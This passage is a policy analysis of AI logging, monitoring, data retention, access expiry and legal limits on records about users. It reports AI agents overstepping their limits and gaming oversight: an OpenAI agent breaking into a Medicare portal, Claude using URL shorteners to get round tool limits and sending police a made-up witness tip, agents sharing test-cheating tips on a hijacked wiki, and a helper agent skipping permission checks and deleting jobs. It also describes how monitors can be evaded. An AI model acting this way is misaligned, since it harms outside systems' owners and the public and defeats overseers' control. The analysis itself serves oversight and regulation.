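A duty to report every blocked request would also change how companies set their classifiers. Blocking a harmless request annoys the user and perhaps gives them a worse answer, so a cautious company can set a low threshold for blocking. That threshold is far too low for reporting, because a mistaken report puts an innocent person's words in front of an official. Under this duty, a company could protect its customers' privacy only by blocking fewer requests, and it would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

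Reporting accounts with several flags, instead of every flagged request, greatly reduces false reports. Suppose the 100 million requests come from ten million accounts that send ten each, and that ten of these accounts sent all the harmful ones. If false alarms fall at random, only about one innocent account will get three or more flags. Nearly every harmful request raises a flag, so all ten guilty accounts will almost certainly get at least three. With a threshold of three flags, the company would report about eleven accounts instead of 100,000 requests.

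False alarms are concentrated among people whose jobs involve dangerous subjects. The pharmacist asks about poisons every week and the engineer asks about attacks every day, so a list of accounts with repeated flags will include many people like them. An intermediary that sends no user codes makes the problem worse, because thousands of people then look like one very suspicious customer. The list will also miss someone who asks a single dangerous question. But an attacker who keeps rephrasing a blocked request will be flagged repeatedly, and those flags together are better evidence than any one of them.

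A legislature would be unwise to write a fixed threshold, such as three flags, into a statute. Ansari draws the same lesson from banking, where regulators adjust the thresholds for suspicious transactions over time.

### Can the company change the log afterwards?

A log is poor evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly edit it. Engineers guard against this with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different record that has the same one. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the code before it:

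hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code for record number n. Suppose the engineer's agent contacted the device in step 90, and the company later wants to hide this. Editing the record changes h₉₀, which is used to compute h₉₁, so every later code up to h₂₁₂ changes too. If the company gave h₂₁₂ to an outside auditor on the day of the task, the auditor can recompute the chain and see that the last code no longer matches. The auditor needs only the code until there is a dispute.

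If no outsider holds the code, the chain proves very little, because the company can edit step 90 and recompute everything after it in less than a second.

A hash chain can't prove that the company recorded every event. If the software never recorded the contact with the device, the other 211 records would still form a valid chain. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has asked OpenAI about reports that some of its earlier tests ran with monitoring systems disconnected. Hashing the logs of such a test would show only that nobody had altered them since they were hashed.

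A hash chain also can't prove that a record was true when the company wrote it. During some of its security tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The false statement was an honest mistake, but a hash chain would have preserved it unchanged, and anyone reading the prompts in those logs would have taken the targets for simulations.

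The best remedy for both problems is a second log that somebody else keeps. The attacked company's web server may have recorded the same visits, and Anthropic could not have edited those entries.

Ansari reports that Anthropic digitally signs the reasoning its models produce, and that Google signs reasoning and tool calls, so each company can tell if a customer has altered the signed text before sending it back. An outsider can't use these signatures to prove where a tool call came from, although a stronger version could allow that.

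### Twenty ways to watch or restrict a model

Much of the technology that governments would need is already in use. In September 2026 Ansari classified twenty mechanisms for governing finished models: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. They include token counts, account identity, signed tool calls, filters and off-switches. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using academic research and copies of four providers' documentation from 22 May 2026. When the evidence was unclear, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

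Fifteen mechanisms received the top rating, "deployable", which means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Logs of the sources behind an answer received this rating even though the model writes the citations itself and nothing protects them against tampering. Of the other five mechanisms, the expert-activation records and a method for running models inside sealed hardware are two or three years away. Two forms of cryptographic evidence about individual answers need more research, and Ansari considers measuring each request's energy use speculative.

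A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second rater was one point more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.74 when large disagreements counted more than small ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven ratings are too few to establish much, but one-point changes to some scores would not affect Ansari's most important finding, about who can get around the mechanisms.

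Ansari considered adversaries at three levels of capability and in four roles: the developer, the organisation that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of an intelligence service. If a state runs the model itself, seventeen fail, and the remaining three (sealed hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits) help only in part.

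Those scores are one author's judgements, not test results, but the reasoning behind them is hard to dispute. Account checks, filters and logs are parts of a company's platform, and a state can avoid them by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Retraining a model can also remove the caution its developer trained into it, though not a filter that the platform runs separately. Rules about logs will therefore work best against careless or moderately skilled people who use commercial services.

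### The log articles of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already contains some duties about logs, but they cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

*Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be built so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and supervise its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. The article does not mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

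Under Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, the system's provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for businesses that use the system. According to the European Commission, those businesses must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Police forces don't have to disclose sensitive operational data under this rule.

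The "provider" is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market under its own name. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on Claude, that firm has the duties in Articles 12 and 19. Anthropic has them only if it sells such a system itself. An AI system that serves as a safety component in a town's water supply is high-risk, but an agent that rewrites the engineer's pump software probably isn't, even though its mistakes could affect the same pump.

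These postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Companies will have to work out for themselves what to record. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, suggests logging each use of the model and tracking the data and training runs behind it, so that engineers can trace a bad answer to its cause. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. If the engineer had to approve each of the agent's 51 file edits, for example, the log would show 51 approvals whether or not she had read any of the edits.

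### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

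OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the team documented it.

The email shows how useful an execution log can be. OpenAI could tell Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface without a password, had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. The agency needed these details to know what to repair and what to look for. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, but that finding depends on the log being complete and accurate.

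The log didn't help Services Australia until someone read it and sent an email. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so other attackers could presumably have used it throughout the intervening weeks. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the anger in Canberra over the delay.

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it. A reporting duty needs both a deadline for the company and a named recipient who reads the messages, including at weekends.

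An automatic warning doesn't guarantee a faster response either, and is useful only if someone has the job of stopping the agent when the warning appears. Casar wrote to OpenAI that its agents had first crossed its internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let the evaluations continue both times.

### What other agents did

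In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had also taken actions it should not have on outside websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said that the effects were minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

Some of these cases would be hard to find in a log. Claude used URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. If a log keeps only the address the model requested, the last row of the table will contain the shortener's address and not the address of the site Claude reached through it.

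In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty. A classifier for cyberattacks would be unlikely to flag this, because browser agents routinely fill in forms. To recognise the problem, a reviewer would have to read the text and realise that the language model had not seen anyone.

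Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site and used it as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. In its public statement, OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of this. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways.

OpenAI is right that a standard would help, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that its agent has broken in. The EU's log articles probably wouldn't have filled the gap, since an internal research agent is not a high-risk system on the market. Under a better rule, the reporting deadline would run from when a company's staff have good reason to believe that an agent entered or changed an outside system without permission. The company would first tell the system's owner, in confidence, what the agent did and how. Because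 staff would report confirmed events rather than classifier flags, the rule would avoid many false alarms.

A company can report these events only if it looks for them. OpenAI searched billions of runs and Anthropic 481 million transcripts, and both then faced public criticism for what they found. A company that had searched less would have had less to disclose. Ansari points to aviation, where airlines can report incidents separately from any question of liability and independent bodies investigate them. A similar system for AI would give companies less reason to avoid looking, and governments would not have to rely on each company to investigate itself.

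## How long should records be kept and permissions last?

A company that offers a restricted model has to set two time limits, one for storing the log and one for the user's permission to use the model. Either can be much longer than the other. The engineer in Seattle might leave her firm on a Friday and still have a working login, even though the AI company deletes its logs overnight. Or she might lose her login that afternoon while the record of her agent's contact with the pump controller stays in storage for months.

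### What a monitoring window is for

The monitoring window is the stretch of past use that a company's safety systems can examine together. With zero data retention (ZDR), the window has traditionally been a single exchange. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, explained the problem with the example of someone who might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

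Suppose an attacker who wants to steal a hospital's patient database asks a model four questions over a month.

- Day 2: Which remote-access products do hospitals use, and which versions have known flaws?
- Day 10: How can I tell which version a server is running?
- Day 18: What does a typical security tool record when someone logs in remotely?
- Day 26: How can I copy a large database overnight without slowing the network?

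A hospital's own network administrator could ask any of these questions. On day 26, a company that can look back only one day sees just a question about copying a database. A company that can look back 30 days sees all four questions, and a rule that flags accounts asking about all four subjects would catch the attacker that day.

An attacker who knows about the window can wait 40 days between questions, so that no 30-day period contains more than one. The four questions then take 120 days, and the hospital may have updated its software by then. Splitting the questions among four accounts is faster, which is why Anthropic wants to connect activity across accounts as well as over time.

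A longer window also makes honest experts look more suspicious. Suppose the administrator asks about each of the four subjects once every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that all four come up on a given day is about 1 in 12,000, but within a given 30 days it is about 82%. The company would need a more specific rule, perhaps one that checks for a single target outside the customer's own network.

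Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of misuse as reasons for keeping data for 30 days. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A program can do that in an hour, so this attack justifies storing data for a day but hardly for a month. The other is espionage and extortion campaigns, which can last for weeks and are a much better argument for 30 days.

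### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers on its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the 5.1 versions added on 31 August, and the 5.2 versions added on 9 November. The requirement applies on every platform that offers them, including the cloud companies' services.

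Most users noticed no difference after the June rule, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. In its consumer apps, Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days, but it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years if the user has allowed training on their chats. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) said that using the new models voided a ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Customers could still use older models under ZDR, or turn on storage in one workspace and leave it off in the others.

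Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it. Under the exception for investigations, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Its staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access.

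Forrester also noted that the 30 days match the period in the June executive order, and concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent. The match is weak evidence for this, because the order's 30 days are for early access to models, which doesn't let officials see anyone's prompts. Forrester's worry makes more sense as a general one about keeping records, since a government can demand only records that exist.

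Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that its data retention requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions.

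The GDPR allows a company to store personal data for a defined purpose for as long as that purpose requires, so Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too strong. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports more mundane obstacles that customers described. A bank has to notify all its customers and update its contracts when it adds a vendor that will hold its data. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be permitted to read them.

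One argument for Anthropic monitoring even customers that seldom plan cyberattacks, such as banks, is that somebody may have stolen their API keys. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, describes this argument as the more grounded one. Anthropic had seen thieves use a customer's account or key to attack that customer's own systems, staff or clients, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

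Little public evidence shows how much the rule has achieved. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such activity on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that the safeguards on those two models work or that the monitoring missed something. Anthropic was able to find the reported cases even though customers of the models involved could still choose ZDR.

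### Zero retention returns

On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. Its post said, without naming Anthropic, that some recent deployments had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. OpenAI also announced Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to detect patterns of misuse across several requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff.

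Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was softening its rule. When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and now 5.2 with zero data retention.

Retention for 30 days is still the default, although Anthropic dropped the requirement according to Willing's headline. The ZDR option is temporary, excludes Mythos, and covers only a customer's internal business applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. A hospital with a direct contract might qualify for its internal tools. The Dublin firm behind the pharmacist's app sells to hospitals, so it would need separate terms with Anthropic before it could offer them ZDR.

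OpenAI's promise also has limits. It covers approved business customers who use the API, but not people with a consumer ChatGPT plan. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after written notice. It may then store those customers' content in encrypted form, which human reviewers can't see unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may also store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Its dedicated API for agents isn't eligible for ZDR, even though agents do the most work unsupervised.

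The two companies' policies are therefore more alike than their announcements suggest. Both store API content for about 30 days by default, exempt some businesses, and can end the exemption. The main difference in June was that Anthropic ended it for everyone who wanted the new models, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to end it for individual customers. OpenAI's approach exposes fewer people's data, but it requires OpenAI to suspect the right customers in advance, which is difficult because a bank whose API key has been stolen looks like any other bank.

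### What India and China require

India and China both require companies to keep logs for about six months, under cybersecurity rules that apply far beyond AI. India's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (CERT-In, 2022) require service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies to switch on logs for all their computer systems and keep them for "a rolling period of 180 days".

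Companies must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, and supply the logs with the report. Reportable incidents include suspicious activity affecting AI systems. The directions also require companies to keep the logs in India. Storing so much is expensive, and Mondaq's *New cyber security directions issued by CERT-In* reports that some companies approached the agency about cost and feasibility, so the rules may be applied less strictly than they are written.

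Article 23 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to record the operation of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for "no fewer than six months" (translation published by CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Article 30 requires them to give technical support to the police and the security services. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026 with higher fines and a wider reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

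| Rule | What the company keeps | Period | Upper limit in the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Covered Models | Prompts and answers | 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, API default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| India, CERT-In | Logs of all computer systems | 180 days | No |
| China, Article 23 (CSET) | Relevant network logs | At least six months | No |
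| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Automatically generated logs | At least six months | Not in the log articles |

Anthropic stores what people wrote, whereas neither Asian rule mentions prompts, so the table does not show that India requires six times as much as Anthropic keeps. A network log typically records which address connected to which server, when, and how much data it sent. An AI company could argue that such metadata satisfies both rules. A cautious company might store the prompts as well, because a regulator could later decide that "all" or "relevant" includes them.

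The United States appears to have no general law that sets how long an AI company must keep prompts, but courts can order a company to stop deleting them.

### The *New York Times* order

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's stored answers as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, and asked instead whether it could separate out the chats that users had asked to delete, or anonymise them. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without a court order.

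On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep and segregate, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI could therefore no longer keep its promise to delete chats within 30 days, although the users who had relied on that promise were not parties to the case.

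OpenAI appealed to the district judge in an objection filed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calling the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI had an interest in keeping evidence from its opponents, but it was right about the number of people affected.

The order ended by agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, lifted OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the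 publishers had named, most of them news sites. The publishers could probably have used a list like that from the start, which would have spared nearly all other users from having their data preserved.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the opposing side 88 million stored logs. These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, so they may not be the chats that the 2025 order saved from deletion.

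OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because the company never had their data. A court order against deleting logs can't recover logs that a company never stored.

### What a longer period buys

Investigators often learn of an incident long after it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after the agent broke in. If the team had first looked on that day, a log of the break-in kept for only 30 days would have been deleted more than three weeks earlier.

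Anthropic had an even longer gap in monitoring, from May 2025 to April 2026, when it ran the systems used by its outside data workers without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it used a newer model to review them. According to ai.rud.is, that review flagged 62 transcripts outside authorised testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it could have checked only the last of the eleven months.

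The transcripts were valuable because they contained text. A list of old classifier verdicts would have been useless here. It would not help much with the hospital attacker, because the classifier would have marked each of the attacker's four questions "harmless".

But thieves could steal the same records. If the pharmacist sends 20 prompts a day, a thief who copies everything gets 600 prompts under a 30-day limit and 3,600 under a 180-day limit. Six months of prompts may also reveal things that no single month does, such as the course of an illness or the preparation of a lawsuit.

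Keeping a record longer also makes it more likely to be stolen. Suppose thieves copy a company's entire store at random times, once every ten years on average. A prompt kept for 30 days has a 0.8% chance of being stolen. The chance rises to about 5% at 180 days and 39% at five years. Keeping a record longer similarly makes it more likely that the company will hand it over in response to a prosecutor's over-broad demand.

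Keeping records for thirty days is a defensible default for spotting attacks in progress, at least on the few models that could do serious damage. It serves later investigations poorly, but storing everyone's prompts for six months or a year would be an expensive fix. Most of what investigators need will concern accounts that somebody already suspects, so it makes more sense to preserve those accounts' records quickly and let the rest expire. That would not have helped with Anthropic's eleven-month gap, because nobody knew there was anything to suspect. A longer period is easier to justify for data workers than for a hospital's staff, because data workers use the models as part of a paid job and can be told in advance that the company stores their work.

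### When a permission runs out

A US export licence normally lasts four years, though the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke it sooner. That is reasonable for a machine tool, which changes little in four years. But Anthropic released three generations of Fable and Mythos in five months. A permission granted in June for "Mythos" would by November have covered a model that no official had considered, and one limited to Mythos 5 would have become obsolete. A permission with an expiry date should therefore also name a version or require a review whenever the model's abilities change.

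Under the letters that governed Mythos 5 in June, access had no end date, but Lutnick could change the list of approved organisations at any time. A fixed end date is easier for a hospital or a bank to plan around. It also means an official has to decide again, so an old approval doesn't stay in place just because nobody has looked at it.

AI companies already offer some users time-limited access, though for commercial reasons. Anthropic has offered six months on a premium plan to maintainers of open-source software, and up to a year of discounted access to verified scientists. Neither offer restricts a dangerous capability, but the same account systems could end a user's access to one on a set date.

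How often a company should repeat an identity check depends on which fact it is checking. Adults remain adults and citizenship rarely changes, but people change jobs often. Suppose a customer has 1,000 approved users and 150 of them leave each year. If the AI company renews the list once a year, on average about 75 people on it will have already left. With quarterly renewal, the number falls to about 19. Asking the employer to confirm the list every quarter takes little work and requires no new passport scans, so for business customers it is a better use of effort than photographing everyone again.

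Expiry also limits what people can do with stolen access. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors at its data vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that access remained possible for several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of the tip. A key that expired daily would have cut off access sooner, unless the contractors could use the same flaw to get another one. Anthropic requires a fresh login every hour for its own most privileged cloud accounts.

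No AI law in the United States, the EU, China or India appears to limit how long a user can keep access to a model, or to set how often companies must recheck business customers. The GUARD Act would require repeated age checks for companion chatbots, but it is still a bill. For now, these periods depend on contracts, company policy and occasionally letters from the Commerce Department.

### How long may an agent run?

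Permission for an agent raises a further problem, because the agent can keep working after the person who started it has gone home. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on" agents, each with its own computer, that take on continuing responsibilities within rules their owner sets. Such agents have no natural finishing time, and no AI law appears to set a maximum running time.

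An operator can set a time limit by giving the agent a credential that expires. Before each tool call, the software around the agent checks the credential and refuses the call if the credential has expired. The engineer's agent worked on her pump software for two hours and 45 minutes, so a two-hour limit would have stopped it 45 minutes early, perhaps with one file half rewritten. A sensible limit lets the agent finish or undo the current change, and then a person decides whether it should continue.

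Even then, time is a crude measure of risk. The agent took a step about every 47 seconds, so two hours would have allowed it about 150 steps, and it could have done serious damage on the first. Limits on what an agent may access matter more than time limits, which are mostly useful for stopping agents that people have forgotten about and ending permissions that nobody remembers granting.

In one such case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but, according to ai.rud.is, can't confirm this because it wasn't logging that employee's use. An expiry date on the old instructions might have prevented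 the deletion, and even a log kept for only one day would probably have shown why it happened.

Helper agents should lose their permissions no later than the agent that started them. When a company withdraws a person's access, it also has to cancel their API keys and stop any agents still running under their name. It can do this within minutes on its own systems, but an intermediary may take longer, and nobody can take back the answers a user has already received.

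The retention period for records can also begin when access is withdrawn. India's five-year period for customer records begins only when the customer leaves, so someone who rents a server there for three years stays on file for at least eight.

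## When may a state require, and read, records about users?

Suppose France ordered AI companies to keep every prompt for six months, and the police later wanted to read the pharmacist's question about a nerve agent. Judges would have to decide whether the state may force a company to keep such a record and when officials may read it. European courts have concentrated on the duty to keep records, while American courts have mostly accepted such duties and argued about who may read the records.

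### Duties to keep records in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, requires comparing the collection with less intrusive ways to achieve that purpose. For example, a company that has to keep children away from a product can confirm that a user is over 18 without storing a copy of their passport.

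A company also needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. One is a legal obligation, but only if it arises under EU law or the law of a member state. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on this ground to collect the pharmacist's nationality under the US order of June 2026. It would have had to argue that its interest in obeying the order outweighed her privacy.

The French parliament could create a legal obligation, but only within the limits of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU Court of Justice worked out those limits in cases about phone and internet records. A 2006 directive made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled the directive, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any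 crime, and did not require a court to approve access. The Court did find that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, because companies did not have to keep the content of messages. That reasoning would not apply to a duty to keep prompts, because prompts are content.

Several governments kept similar national laws, and the Court rejected those as well. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it set out what a state may still require. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for an AI company.

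| What companies may have to keep | For what purpose | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | A serious and genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review | Metadata on all requests |
| Traffic and location data for selected groups or places | Serious crime | Metadata on selected accounts |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime; since a 2024 ruling any crime, if companies store the addresses strictly apart from other data | IP addresses |
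| Everyone's civil identity | Any crime | Account holders' names |
| Data that companies already hold, frozen on request | Serious crime | Logs of a suspected account |

The table has no row for content because none of these laws required companies to keep it. A short retention period does not make a blanket duty to keep data lawful. Germany had cut its retention period to ten weeks, and to four weeks for location data, but the Court rejected that law in 2022 because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's habits and contacts.

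Most of these rulings interpret rules for telecoms companies, and a chatbot is probably not a telecoms service. But in 2020 the Court held that the GDPR also prevents states from imposing general data retention on companies that host content online. A six-month duty to keep everyone's prompts for the police would therefore almost certainly be struck down, while a duty to record account holders' names would have a good chance of being upheld. The log duties in the EU's AI Act are easier to defend because they cover only high-risk systems, are meant for tracing malfunctions, and are overridden by data protection law where the two conflict.

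These rulings limit what a state can force companies to keep. They don't stop a company from storing prompts for its own safety work, as Anthropic does for 30 days, and the police can then ask for what it has stored. In a 2021 Estonian case, the Court held that a judge or another independent body, not a prosecutor, must approve police access to traffic and location data beforehand.

### Duties to keep records in the United States

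US federal law has no general principle of data minimisation, and the leading case favours the government. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks record their customers' identities and keep copies of their cheques. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld this duty by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the government learns nothing when a bank keeps a copy, since officials still need legal process to see it.

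Two years later, that safeguard proved weak in *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents had used subpoenas to obtain a suspected whiskey distiller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no right to object because he had given the information to the banks and the records belonged to them. Under the two cases together, the state can require banks to keep records because the law controls who reads them, and officials can then read those records because the customer shared the information with the bank. Congress added some protection for bank customers in 1978.

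Justice Lewis Powell, who later wrote the opinion in *Miller*, voted with the majority in *Shultz* but warned that financial records can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. He thought that extending the duty much further would raise harder questions. Prompts reveal beliefs far more directly than cheques do, so a general duty to store them could raise those questions.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more promising defence against identity checks. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is closer to chatbot use because it concerned readers. The post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the Court found that people would hesitate to put their names to such a request. An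 American who has to show a passport before asking a model about communism or nerve agents might hesitate for the same reason.

Supporters of identity checks can now cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Court, again by six votes to three, upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. It applied a more lenient test than it had to earlier internet laws, and did not ask whether Texas had chosen the least restrictive means. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to check who is a child.

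This reasoning supports a law about sexual chatbots much more than one about general models, because most of what people ask a general model is speech that the state cannot keep even from children. The Texas law also required checking only whether a visitor was an adult. Checks on users of a specialised hacking model are easier to defend, because the government can argue that it is regulating a tool for breaking into computers rather than a source of information.

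Export law could require AI companies to keep records without any new statute. Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years, and the Commerce Department can ask to inspect them. If the department were right that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, it could argue that AI companies have to keep records of those answers for five years.

### What each kind of demand can obtain

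American officials use several kinds of legal demand, and each lets them obtain different parts of a log. The table assumes that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on emails and other stored data, covers AI companies.

| Demand | Who approves it | What officials must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, payment details, login times, IP addresses |
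| Court order under the Act | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material | Other metadata |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, and a precise description of what to search for | Prompts, answers and files |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a national security investigation | Limited facts about a user's identity |

Intelligence agencies can also obtain content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), through a secret court.

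Suppose investigators think that the engineer's agent damaged a town's water pump. A subpoena to the AI company would give them her employer's name and billing details, and her employer could match the user code to her. A court order might also give them the times of the agent's 212 steps. They would need a warrant to get her prompt and the commands the agent ran.

It is unclear whether the classifier's verdict is metadata or content, and no court appears to have decided. OpenAI counts such labels as metadata, but the Act defines content to include any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. The label "chemical weapons" on the pharmacist's question reveals the question's substance, so a court should require a warrant for it.

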